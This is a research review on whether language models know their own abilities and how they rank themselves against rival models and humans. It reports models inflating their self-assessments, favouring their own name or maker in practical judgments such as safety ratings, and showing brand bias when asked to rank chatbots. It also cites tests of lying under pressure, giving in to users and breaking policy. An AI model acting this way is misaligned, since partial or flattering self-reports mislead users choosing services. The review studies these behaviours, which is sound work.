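They call their measure pairwise calibration, although it is a measure of discrimination. For each question, they subtracted one model's confidence from the other's, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and did the same with the results. They then calculated how well the two sets of differences agreed, using a correlation called Kendall's tau. Here is an example with ten questions and two models:

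| Question | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Both say yes | Both right |
| 4, 5, 6 | Both say no | Both wrong |
| 7 | A yes, B no | A right, B wrong |
| 8 | A yes, B no | A wrong, B right |
| 9 | A no, B yes | A right, B wrong |
| 10 | A no, B yes | A wrong, B right |

Ten questions make 45 pairs of questions. A pair counts as concordant (C) if the question on which A has the larger lead in confidence is also the one on which A has the larger lead in results. It counts as discordant (D) if the order is reversed. The formula also adjusts for ties:

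tau = (C − D) / √[(45 − pairs tied on confidence) × (45 − pairs tied on results)]

In the table, 13 pairs are concordant and 13 are discordant, so tau is 0. If A had been right and B wrong on question 8, there would be 20 concordant and 6 discordant pairs, and tau would be 14 / √(28 × 27), or about 0.51. If B had also been right and A wrong on question 9, the more confident model would have won every time and tau would be 1.

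By the usual measure, both models in the table know a good deal about their chances. Each gets five questions right, and its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.8. But A's confidence also predicts B's results with an AUROC of 0.8, and B's predicts A's equally well. A comparison of differences cancels this shared information, as the corresponding equation for covariance shows, with c for confidence and r for results:

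cov(c<sub>A</sub> − c<sub>B</sub>, r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>) = cov(c<sub>A</sub>, r<sub>A</sub>) + cov(c<sub>B</sub>, r<sub>B</sub>) − cov(c<sub>A</sub>, r<sub>B</sub>) − cov(c<sub>B</sub>, r<sub>A</sub>)

The first two terms on the right measure how well each model's confidence fits its own results, and the last two measure how well it fits the other model's results. If each model's confidence fits both sets of results equally well, the right side is zero.

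In the real data, the average tau across pairs of models was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, which is statistically distinguishable from zero but far too small to be useful. Moran and Whiting also shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each result with its confidence. This estimates what tau would have been if each model's confidence had fitted its own results just as well but had been unrelated to other models' confidence or results. Tau was clearly higher in the shuffled data than in the real data on every benchmark except MathBench, the easier of the two mathematics tests. Almost all the information in the models' confidence was therefore shared between models.

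Even a small positive tau can arise without self-knowledge. Suppose the two models with thresholds at 70 and 40 can each solve exactly the questions they say they can. On questions between 40 and 70, A is more confident and does better, and on all other questions the two are equally confident and do equally well. Tau is 1, although neither model has any information beyond the shared scale and its own threshold. Moran and Whiting therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of models with similar accuracy. Tau fell to zero on SQuAD and every other benchmark except MathBench, so when two similarly accurate models disagreed about whether they could answer a question, the confident one was no more likely to be right.

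### Solving the problem to answer the question

On MathBench the average tau was 0.072, and it held up among equally able models, which could have been the first sign of self-knowledge specific to a model. Moran and Whiting then divided the models by whether their developers had trained them to reason at length. The signal came almost entirely from pairs with one model of each kind, for which the median tau was 0.129. Pairs of two reasoning models, or two models without that training, showed nothing significant.

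The reasoning models often solved the problem when the researchers asked only whether they could solve it. The researchers counted a reply as an attempt if it had at least three of five features: phrases such as "therefore", mathematical notation, words for computation, numbered steps and a length above 120 words. They had no labelled examples to test this rule on, so they checked it by reading a sample of replies.

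Moran and Whiting regard attempting a task before estimating confidence as a way around the question, because they wanted to know whether a model can judge its ability without using it. Other researchers have treated the same behaviour as an improvement in reasoning models' calibration. Both views are reasonable, and which one matters depends on how the estimate will be used. An estimate based on a real attempt is better for deciding whether to trust an answer. It is less useful for deciding who should do the task, because the attempt has already used much of the effort that handing it over would save.

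### Predicting a model without asking it

If a model's confidence is mostly shared with other models, their confidence should predict its results about as well as its own does. Moran and Whiting tested this by picking a model with typical accuracy and confidence on each benchmark and asking it about every question 20 times. They used its share of yes replies as its own estimate, and the share of all models that answered yes when asked once as the group consensus. The table gives the AUROC of both measures for predicting the chosen model's results.

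| Benchmark | Model | Own estimate | Group consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
| LegalBench | Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| MathBench | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |

The consensus did better in six of the seven cases and tied in the other. Averaging many different models cancels out their individual errors, which asking one model 20 times cannot do, so the consensus could do better even if the models had some weak private information.

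The models' replies contained information that their final answers left out. Moran and Whiting trained a simple statistical classifier on features of the question and of the model's explanation of its confidence, such as its length and the number of hedging words. On LegalBench the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.79, while Gemini Flash's own estimate was slightly worse than chance. The classifier also beat the models' own estimates on MathBench and MMLU-Pro. It had the advantage of learning from past results, which the models did not see.

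Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, found a similar pattern when models judged how well they recognised the names of people and things. The models' answers followed how famous a name was much more closely than what they themselves could recall about it. The study tested 36 models on thousands of names, counting a name as recognised only if the model gave a specific, correct fact that it could not have guessed. It also asked models from three vendors which of two names they recognised better, and built a scale for each model from its choices. The three vendors' scales correlated with each other at about 0.90. A model's scale correlated at about 0.6 with how widely the 36 models recognised a name, but at about 0 with the model's own record on names it had shown it knew. Limiting the last comparison to known names leaves less variation to predict, so it may make the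 models look worse than they are. The models almost never claimed to know an invented name better than one they knew.

### Asking about AI agents in general

The consensus test changes who gives the answer, and Blandfort and Pawar also changed whom the question was about. They used nine evaluations. One measured accuracy on exam questions, and the other eight measured other behaviour, such as demographic bias, giving in to a user who objects to a correct answer, lying under pressure and breaking company policy. They tested nine models and ran three of them both with and without reasoning, which made 12 entries.

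Researchers divided each evaluation into conditions, such as exam subjects, and measured how often a model showed the behaviour in each. They asked the model to predict these rates for itself, then for "capable AI agents in general". If the models knew anything particular about themselves, their predictions for themselves should have matched their behaviour better than their predictions for AI agents in general.

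When the models could see the exact test items, their predictions about themselves matched their behaviour no better than their predictions about AI agents in general. The average correlations were 0.24 and 0.28, a difference within the margin of error. The average of the other models' self-predictions correlated with a model's behaviour at 0.35. Each model's self-predictions correlated with its own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25.

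The results for accuracy alone, on 23 exam subjects with 20 questions each, look different at first because some of the correlations are much higher:

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's accuracy by subject |
|---|---|
| Description of the test, asked about itself | 0.06 |
| Description of the test, asked about AI agents in general | 0.10 |
| Exact questions, asked about itself | 0.43 |
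| Exact questions, asked about AI agents in general | 0.40 |
| Exact questions, other models' answers about themselves | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured accuracy | 0.83 |

Seeing the questions helped the models predict much better, but asking about "you" instead of AI agents in general made almost no difference. The best predictor was the other models' accuracy in the same subjects, which doesn't require asking any model for a prediction.

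This is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems, because there was so little for a model to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the model-specific share of the variation as

1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between a model's results and the average of the other models' results, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow. In accuracy, r was about 98% of c, which gives the share of about 4%. A model with perfect knowledge of its own peculiarities would have gained hardly anything from it.

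The other evaluations gave models more opportunity to show self-knowledge. In one, an airline's customer service agent had to follow company policy while a user pressed it to break the rules. About 97% of the reliable variation in behaviour was specific to the model. Even after seeing the exact items, the models' predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at only 0.11. But they had to forecast a long conversation from its opening, and the test had just seven conditions.

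A few results are consistent with some self-knowledge. Across all nine evaluations, self-predictions made from the exact items added slightly to what the other models' behaviour predicted, with a partial correlation of 0.12. Most of this gain came from the evaluations of demographic bias and giving in to objections. Blandfort and Pawar point out that a model could produce such a result just by reading the items differently from the other models.

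They also had six smaller models predict the accuracy of named models, including themselves, on each subject. When the predictors had only a description of the test, their predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.16 for themselves and 0.15 for the others. Every other model predicted Llama 3.3's strong and weak subjects better than Llama 3.3 did.

When the predictors could see the questions, the figures rose to 0.41 for predictions about themselves and 0.21 for predictions about others. This gap may not reflect self-knowledge, because a model's predictions about a rival fitted the predictor's own results (0.28) better than the rival's (0.21). Models seem to work on the questions they see, and what they find easy or hard then affects their predictions, whichever model the prompt names. The self-prediction advantage for accuracy nearly disappeared in the final test, which used subjects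 the researchers had held back.

### A flattering shift

Models predicted better results for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves when given only a description and 9 points lower when given the exact items. For accuracy, they predicted rates about 7 points higher for themselves from a description and 2 points higher from the exact items.

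This resembles overplacement, but "capable AI agents in general" have no measured score, so we can't tell whether a given model should have ranked itself above them. Given only a description, models underestimated their own accuracy by 8 points on average. Their predictions for AI agents in general were 15 points below the models' actual accuracy, so the more flattering prediction was also closer to that accuracy. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results and present it as descriptive.

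The wording of the questions may explain part of the shift in harmful behaviour. Models often stated a policy and gave a rate of exactly zero when asked "would you", but more often estimated a frequency when asked about AI agents in general.

### Training a model on its own record

The obvious remedy is to teach a model about itself. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on how a question's wording affected their own answers. For many kinds of behaviour, they measured how much more often a model claimed the behaviour when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". They chose this tendency because, unlike most behaviour, it varies a lot between models.

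All four models got better at predicting their own tendencies for kinds of behaviour that were not in the training data. But the training also changed those tendencies, by an average of 0.05 in Gemma and 0.27 in Llama on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always). Llama's predictions after training therefore partly described its earlier behaviour. Training it again on its new behaviour could shift that behaviour again, so one round is enough only if the behaviour barely changes, as was nearly the case for Gemma. The training also did not consistently improve the models' predictions of other behaviour from exact test items.

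### Evidence for some private access

The best-known evidence that models have private access to facts about themselves comes from *Looking Inward* (2025), by Binder, Chua and colleagues. They trained models to predict simple properties of their own responses, such as the second word, from the prompt alone. They then trained a different model to make the same predictions about the first model, using examples of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second model did. If a model's knowledge of its behaviour came only from outside observation, the second model should have done as well, at least given enough examples. Blandfort and Pawar object that the number of training examples limits how well the second model can do, so outperforming it is a weaker test than outperforming predictions based on other models' known behaviour.

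They also gave Llama this kind of training. Its descriptions of its own demographic bias then matched its behaviour better, but only because its behaviour had become more like that of other models and so easier to predict. This shows that a model trained to predict its next word does not necessarily learn about its broader tendencies. It doesn't refute the original result, which was about single responses.

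Ackerman's Delegate Game tests what models know about themselves through their choices instead of asking them directly. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, each of 11 models either answered a question or left it to a teammate, aiming for as many correct team answers as possible. Each model had earlier answered all the questions alone, which showed what it knew, and it could see how its teammate had done on similar questions. A model that recognises what it doesn't know can raise the team's score by delegating those questions.

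Eight of the 11 models gained from delegating on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, but only two did on SimpleQA, which asks for short factual answers. The question format explained much of the difference. Several models that had failed on the factual questions succeeded when they were given a list of options, and most did worse on the science questions when the options were removed.

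A gain in score also depends on how readily a model delegates and on whether it gives the same answer twice. For a more direct measure, the researchers correlated the decision to answer or delegate with whether the model had been right when it worked alone. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model delegated exactly the questions it had got wrong. Most models' correlations were significantly above zero in both formats, but the highest was 0.32. A model with that correlation that knows half the answers and delegates half the questions would decide correctly 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

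The signal was stronger in larger and more recent models, and it remained after the researchers controlled for surface features of the questions. Claude models did better than expected from their general ability and Gemini models did worse, which suggests that later training also has an effect. But controlling for surface features doesn't rule out the shared difficulty signal. A model might delegate a question because most models get that subject wrong, and still score well.

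The same researchers tried to test whether models can anticipate their own answers. They showed a model a question it had answered before, without its answer, told it that the answer had been wrong, and asked for a different one. Several recent models changed their answers more often than when told only that the answer had been lost. A model would seem to need some idea of its earlier answer to avoid repeating it, but some models may have just chosen more randomly, as Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did.

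*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, August 2026) covers more kinds of self-prediction with newer models. It tested 18 models on nine types of task, such as predicting whether an extra instruction would change their answer. Because some behaviour is easy to guess, the benchmark subtracts the score of a simple rule based only on the model's overall pattern, such as "the answer never changes". A model that does no better than the rule scores 0, and no score can exceed 1. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best average, 0.147.

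One task was to predict the chance of answering a question correctly. On one question, Claude Opus 4.7 gave itself a 60% chance and was wrong in all five attempts. It still earned 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 points before the subtraction, which is why the raw scores look better than they should. In the standard version, the prompt also reveals the correct answer, so the model predicts whether it would agree with a solution it can already see. The task is therefore a poor measure of how confident a model is in advance, although hiding the answer lowered the average raw score of six models only from 0.79 to 0.76.

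Zeng and colleagues trained models from three families on a mixture of such tasks, and the average score rose in all three. They then tested whether each model predicted its own behaviour better than another model could. In some tests, Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, apparently because Qwen was the stronger model. But when Qwen was paired with OpenAI's GPT-OSS, each model had an advantage in predicting its own behaviour on one task. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a model can learn to predict its behaviour without privileged access to its own workings.

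### Which findings conflict

Moran and Whiting report no sign of self-knowledge specific to a model, while the Delegate Game found metacognition in most of the models that played it. These findings are compatible because the Delegate Game did not test whether self-knowledge was specific to the model. It compared a model's choices with its own results, and by that standard Moran and Whiting's models also did better than chance in six of the seven cases in their table.

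The results of Binder and of Blandfort and Pawar are also mostly compatible, because the two teams asked models about different things. A model may compute something close to its next word while it reads a prompt, and training could teach it to report the result. How often it gives in to users across a whole subject is a pattern over many conversations, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single run through the network represents it. A benchmark score is likewise a pattern over many questions. Success on one question is more like the next word, but to predict it a model must also know whether its answer would be right.

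Binder's results conflict with those of Zeng and colleagues. Both teams compared a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about that model, and only Binder's team found a consistent advantage for the model itself. The teams used different tasks and models of different strength, and either difference could explain the conflict. The evidence supports private access in some settings, but not as a general property of language models.

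Researchers also disagree about whether stronger models know themselves better. The Delegate Game suggests that they do, but the newest models it tested date from 2025. Blandfort and Pawar compared small models with three much newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and found that the newer models' self-descriptions were only 0.02 better. The uncertainty range, from −0.12 to 0.17, is too wide to exclude a modest improvement. Zeng and colleagues found that models' rankings on their benchmark did not simply follow general ability. Stronger models may be better at recognising difficult questions, which would help them in the Delegate Game without making their predictions any more specific to themselves.

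### Strengths and weaknesses are not a rank

None of these tests settles whether a model knows its overall rank, because most of them deliberately remove overall ability from the comparison. Blandfort and Pawar's correlations would stay the same if a model scored ten points higher in every subject. Moran and Whiting's test of equally able models excludes pairs in which one model is clearly better.

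A model could fail every test of individuated metacognition and still know how it ranks against other models. In the example of the two models with thresholds at 70 and 40, neither has private information about particular questions, and A can solve everything that B can and more. If each has its threshold in the right place, their confidence still shows which one is better.

Moran and Whiting found only a weak relationship between a model's average confidence and its average accuracy across the 20 models. Each model tended to be confident or cautious whatever the subject. How often models said yes in one test correlated at about 0.5 with how often they said yes in another, and Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident. Choosing the more confident model would therefore often mean choosing the one that says yes more readily.

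Even this is indirect evidence about rank, because the models rated only themselves. A model that predicts it will succeed at every task may predict the same for its rivals.

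## What models believe about themselves and rival models

Researchers usually study what a model believes about its rivals by asking it about them by name, and the names themselves have a large effect on the answers.

### Good words for its own name

In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2026) adapted a method psychologists use to study people's implicit attitudes. They gave a model 16 words, half positive (such as "smart", "success" and "love") and half negative (such as "dumb", "failure" and "war"). The model had to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each word. A score of 1 means the model put its own name after all the positive words and its rival's name after all the negative ones, and 0.5 means no preference.

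On their companies' chat websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each favoured their own name over the other two. The model's own name came out ahead in at least 69 of the 80 conversations for each pairing, and average scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.98. Across 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries, the researchers found strong self-preference in eight models.

The preference disappeared when GPT-4o ran through its API, which developers use to build the model into their own software. There, GPT-4o favoured GPT over Claude in 120 conversations and Claude over GPT in 118. The websites add hidden instructions that begin by identifying the model. The API does not add these instructions, and without them GPT-4o often could not clearly identify itself.

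### Giving a model another model's name

This allowed Lehr and colleagues to choose the model's identity by adding one line to the instructions that named either the real model or its rival. They then repeated the word task. The table shows how often the model favoured its real name.

| Model | Rival | Told its real name | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Gemini | 227 of 240 | 0 of 240 |
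| GPT-4o | Claude | 218 of 238 | 0 of 240 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT | 239 of 240 | 137 of 240 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude | 215 of 240 | 21 of 240 |

In three of the four pairings, swapping the name reversed the preference. The exception was Gemini, which still leaned towards its real name when told that it was ChatGPT. It may not have fully adopted the new identity. In a separate task with words such as "I" and "them", it linked itself to GPT in 108 of 240 conversations and to Gemini in 78, with 54 ties. When told that it was Claude, it linked itself to Claude in 233 of 240.

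The researchers also invented a model called Kingo and a company, Ramp AI, that had supposedly trained it. When GPT-4o believed it was Kingo, it gave Kingo nearly all the good words and GPT the bad ones. Kingo had no reputation or benchmark scores for GPT-4o to recall, so familiarity cannot explain the result.

If we read GPT-4o's preferences as rankings, it put GPT above Gemini when it took itself to be GPT, and reversed the order when it took itself to be Gemini. At least one of those rankings must be wrong. Its abilities were the same in every condition, so neither ranking can be based on a comparison of what the two models can do.

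A model may have good reason for its high opinion of itself, and may apply that opinion to any name it is given. The experiments suggest that the opinion comes before the name, because two models preferred words such as "me" to words such as "them" even when nobody had told them who they were. But such an opinion would still be poor evidence of rank, because GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude each favoured itself over the other two, and they cannot all be the best.

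The preference extended to companies. GPT-4o's score for OpenAI over Google was 0.98 under its real name and 0.10 when it was told it was Gemini. The pattern was weaker for chief executives. Even under its real name, GPT-4o preferred Google's Sundar Pichai to OpenAI's Sam Altman, possibly because of how each man appears in its training text.

Most of the 16 words have little to do with ability, so the task measures something closer to liking than to rank. Lehr and colleagues therefore also asked for practical judgments, including the safety of a medical chatbot on a seven-point scale. Under its real name, GPT-4o gave a GPT-powered chatbot 4.77 and a Gemini-powered one 4.61. When told that it was Gemini, it gave the GPT-powered chatbot 4.57 and the Gemini-powered one 5.12. Gemini 2.0 Flash was less partial. Under its real name, it rated a Claude-powered chatbot slightly above a Gemini-powered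 one.

Across these practical tests, which also covered job candidates and security software, the models significantly favoured the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons. The differences were often below a quarter of a point. A randomly chosen rating of the identity-linked option had about a 66% chance of being higher than a randomly chosen rating of the other option. Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased hardly changed this preference.

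Newer models differ more from one another. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) posed as a user considering investing in a particular AI company and asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to pop. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no bias towards their own company, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models, which probably makes Claude look worse than the others. Even so, the GPT and Gemini results show that models don't always favour their makers.

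### Asking for a ranking

People choosing an AI service may ask a chatbot which one is best. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) included such requests in a test of manipulative behaviour in 14 older models. A reply counted as "brand bias" if it made the model, its maker or its products seem better in any way. In one example, a Meta model asked to rank chatbots preferred Meta's Llama.

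The rate of brand bias averaged 29%, ranging from 1% for Mistral 7B to 64% for GPT-4. Among the larger commercial models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a rate of 22% and GPT-4o 63%. Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke the behaviour, so ordinary users would see different rates.

The brand bias rates also don't measure how often the models were wrong, because the researchers did not check the models' claims against benchmark results. A model that accurately said it was better than its competitors could still be counted as biased. Such a claim was more likely to be accurate from GPT-4, which was among the strongest models tested, than from Mistral 7B. The graders were also language models, and the one from the Gemini family judged brand bias in Gemini's replies more leniently than the other two did.

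A test of whether models rank their own company accurately has to account for any real advantage its products have. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) did this by comparing benchmark results with the rankings that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models gave their own company and its competitors. The prompts covered coding, mathematics, scientific reasoning, general knowledge and operational matters.

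The models ranked their own companies' products an average of 0.2 positions too high, equivalent to one position too high in one ranking out of five. Dubash and Friedler found self-promotion in models from all three companies, most strongly in OpenAI's.

This is overplacement measured in ranks instead of scores, and it is small. Three things make it hard to interpret:

- A company that leads a benchmark cannot rank itself above its true position, so this measure can catch overplacement only where a company is behind. Differences between the companies may therefore partly reflect which of them was ahead.
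- Benchmark rankings are uncertain enough that a different choice of tasks could move a company by more than 0.2 positions.
- A model may rank its company too high because it has not heard of a competitor's latest release. That would be ignorance about rivals, not favouritism.

Models may also recommend what is popular. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) examined whether models choose their own provider's services when they write software, using 20 tasks for which several providers offer a suitable service. According to the paper, such a preference does not prove that affiliation caused it, partly because the alternatives differ in popularity and maturity. In some cases, an early choice of provider persisted in up to 90% of later files that did not need to depend on it, so a small initial preference could have large effects, whatever its cause.

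Dubash and Friedler's audit comes closest to checking a model's stated rank, but it covers companies' products, not the particular model answering. Anthropic's benchmark of "self-preferential bias" covers 16 models, but it measures how often a bias appears, not whether a model's ranking is correct, and the evaluator is itself a Claude model. Blandfort and Pawar asked small models to predict the scores of named models, including themselves, but compared strong and weak subjects rather than overall levels.

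There is still no good test of whether a model can place itself correctly in a list of named models. Such a test would compare models with clear gaps in performance and repeat the questions with the model's name withheld and with a false name. If the ranking changed with the name, as the preferences did in Lehr's experiments, a correct answer would show only that the model had the right name and could recall what people had written about it.

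### Predicting another model's scores

Models know something about other models. In the grading experiment by Betley and colleagues, AI coding agents scored answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher scores to answers labelled with the names of more capable models. They had evidently learned roughly how models rank by ability, though they were wrong to apply that ranking here.

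In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could predict other models' benchmark scores. They collected 2,290 scores for GPT-4 and GPT-4o from published papers. For each score, they wrote a description of the task and the testing method, leaving out the benchmark's name and any results. GPT-5 then used the description to predict the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

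| Results from | Average error, GPT-5 | Average error, guessing the mean | Correlation of GPT-5's predictions with real scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | 14.7 | 21.4 | 0.69 |
| 2025 | 14.8 | 23.0 | 0.62 |

GPT-5 could not have remembered the 2025 results, because they came from papers published after its training data ended. Park and colleagues also had it predict 79 results from newly released papers before search engines had indexed them. Its average error was 15.0 points, compared with 25.5 for guessing the mean.

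These predictions seem better than experts' predictions. Seven doctoral students in the field each predicted 20 scores from the same descriptions, with an average error of 19.6 points. GPT-5 did better on the same items, but seven students are too few to support a general comparison. Accuracy also varies by model. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, had an average error of 19.6 points across the full set and a correlation of about 0.4.

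GPT-5 responded sensibly to signs of difficulty. The researchers rewrote 50 descriptions to vary the number of answer options from 2 to 20, and in every case GPT-5 predicted lower scores as the number of options increased. Its largest errors often came from predicting scores too close to what random guessing would earn, or from underestimating how mistakes accumulate over several steps.

Predictions with an average error of 15 points may still rank models correctly, even when the models' scores differ by only a few points. Suppose two models score 70 and 65. Predictions of 85 and 80 are both 15 points too high but keep the models in the right order. Predictions of 55 and 80 are also 15 points off, but they reverse the order.

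Park and colleagues did not test which of these happens. They did test whether GPT-5 could put results in order, and it was right much more often than chance, but each comparison was between one model's results on two parts of a benchmark. Ranking models requires comparing two models on the same tasks. GPT-5 could have done well by knowing which tasks were hard for models of that generation, without knowing whether GPT-4 or GPT-4o was better at them.

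### Rivals newer than the training data

GPT-5 predicted the scores of two older models, GPT-4 (released in 2023) and GPT-4o (2024). Researchers had published hundreds of papers testing them. The tasks in the 2025 results were therefore new to GPT-5, but its training data could have included a lot about the two models. It would have included nothing about a rival released after that data ended.

A model may treat old information as current. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six small models on facts from after their training data ended. Some answers were out of date and others were invented. Llama 2, whose data ended earliest, in September 2022, gave the most answers of both kinds. A model could make either mistake about its rivals, by naming last year's leader as the current one or by making up a score for a model that isn't in its training data.

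Outdated training data can lead a model to rank itself too high or too low. A model whose training data predates newer rivals will tend to place itself too high. But the data also lacks the model's own results, so it may judge itself by its predecessors and place itself too low. Suppose a company's last model scored 60 on a benchmark, its new one scores 75, and the best competitor has risen from 65 to 80 since the new model's training data ended. The new model may recall that its company trails by five points, which is still correct even though both scores it recalls are 15 points too low. If the competitor had not improved, the new model would be ten points ahead but might still believe it was behind.

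A search engine can help with this if the model uses it well. When Park and colleagues let models search research papers, excluding those that contained the answer, GPT-5's average error fell from 14.7 to 14.0 points, but Qwen3-32B's rose from 19.6 to 20.8. They had first tried GPT-5's ordinary web search but abandoned it because it made about 70% of the papers behind the results identifiable. That spoils a test of prediction, but a model trying to find its rank can look up published results instead of predicting them, as long as it knows which leaderboard entry is its own.

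### Models that mistake who they are

*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* examined 27 models in 2024 and found that seven misidentified themselves. It also collected user reports of such cases. Google's Bard, when asked in Chinese, said that the Chinese company Baidu had developed it, and still said so after the user switched to English. GPT-4 called itself GPT-3 when asked through the API.

The researchers compared the models' outputs and found that models that misidentified themselves wrote quite differently from the models they claimed to be. They concluded that these models were making up their identities and were not relabelled copies. The differences in writing do make relabelling unlikely, but developers could still have trained a model partly on text from another one, which could teach it the wrong name without making the two write alike.

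*STEMMA* tested 16 newer models by hiding questions about identity in puzzles, stories and pictures, and followed up evasive replies with up to three more direct questions. MiniMax-M2.5 stated a false identity outright in 82% of conversations, while GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast almost never did. The problem seems fixable, since the rate fell from 74% in Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% in Qwen3.6-Plus, and from 61% in Kimi-K2.5 to 11% in Kimi-K2.6. These prompts were designed to cause mistakes, and most models would do better if simply asked who they were.

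A question that contains a false assumption can lead a model to misidentify itself. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o which version of Claude it was. On the ChatGPT website, it always corrected them. Through the API, without instructions giving its name, it routinely answered that it was based on Claude 2.0. Gemini 2.0 Flash also usually answered as if it were Claude. Four models trained to reason before answering named the right model family in 314 of 320 replies.

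A model that mistakes itself for another model may claim that model's rank, and the mistake is more convincing when it has more information about the other model. A developer who uses a model through an API can prevent this by stating its exact name in the instructions. All four reasoning models gave only their family name, which is too broad to establish their rank because a family can include both a company's strongest model and its cheapest.

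## How models place themselves against humans

A model's training data contains far more about people than about any rival model, and human abilities change too slowly for that information to go out of date. It should therefore be easier for a model to compare itself with people than with other models. But people's abilities vary widely. A model may do worse than a cardiologist and better than a first-year student on the same question, so "better than humans" means little without specifying which humans and which task. Most of the evidence is indirect, because researchers have usually measured what models expect of people and inferred the comparison with the model itself.

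### Guessing two thirds of the average

In a game that economists use to study strategic reasoning, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. The best guess depends on how the others reason. If they pick at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is two thirds of 50, or 33. If they have all worked that out and guess 33, the best guess is 22. If they have worked that out too, it is 15. After k steps of this reasoning, the guess is

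50 × (2/3)<sup>k</sup>

which shrinks towards 0. If everyone picks 0, no player can do better by changing their own number, which makes 0 the game's Nash equilibrium.

In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play this game. The prompt described their opponents as humans, "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Each model played 50 times against each kind of opponent, for 4,200 trials. Kim classed 21 of the models as "self-aware" and concluded that these models rank themselves as most rational, then other AI models, then humans. The table gives median guesses for that group and for five individual models.

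| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against "AI models like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 "self-aware" models | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These guesses measure what a model expects its opponents to do. A model that guesses 20 against humans expects them to average about 30, which is a good forecast. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment with groups of 18 players, in which students averaged 29 and professionals averaged 19. The winning guess would have been about 19 against the students and 12 against the professionals, and a guess of 0 would almost certainly have lost to both. Any player who knew these averages would guess about 19 against students, however it rated its own ability.

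Kim's classification also guarantees part of the result. To count as self-aware, a model had to guess significantly lower against other AI models than against humans, and its median guess could not rise against models "like you". All 21 self-aware models therefore had to guess lower against AI opponents, as Kim reported they did. Gemini 2.0 Flash was not classified as self-aware because its median rose by half a point. The difference between human and AI opponents is still real, since 23 of all 28 models, including those Kim left out, guessed significantly lower against other AI models than against humans.

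The evidence that models rank themselves first is much weaker. It rests on the gap between guesses against "other AI models" and "AI models like you", and the median gap is zero. Twelve of the 21 models already had a median guess of 0 against other AI models and couldn't go lower. The other nine lowered their medians by 0.25 to 5 points. Kim also points out that the average guess was lower against similar models for 20 of the 21, including GPT-4.1, whose average fell from 5.1 to 0.9.

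That effect is consistent, but a model could show it without ranking itself above others. "Other AI models" might include weak ones, and any doubt about the opponents raises the best guess. A model that has just reasoned to a guess of 0 has good reason to expect the same from a model like itself. At most, the low guess shows that it rates its peers as highly as itself.

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that some people, especially those who reason well strategically, also change their guesses when they play against language models. This does not show that they consider themselves the most rational players in the game.

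Kim's figures suggest that models overrate one another. If the 28 models had played a single game, each using its median guess against other AI models, the average would have been 7.8 and the target 5.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have won with a guess of 5, and the 13 models that guessed 0 would have lost. The 20-point gap between guesses against human and AI opponents may therefore partly reflect models overestimating other AI models.

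Other research finds that models overrate people's reasoning as well. Alekseenko and colleagues described various groups of human opponents to five models from 2024, and all but Llama generally guessed lower than human players had. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models often played "too smart" and lost because they expected people to be more logical than they were. The researchers told each model in its prompt that it was as skilled and intelligent as its opponents, so these guesses are poor evidence of how the models rank themselves.

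The models guessed low without fully understanding the game. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 is the safest choice whatever the opponent does. None of the five models reliably chose 0. In the human experiments, 10% of students and 37% of people at academic conferences on decision-making chose it.

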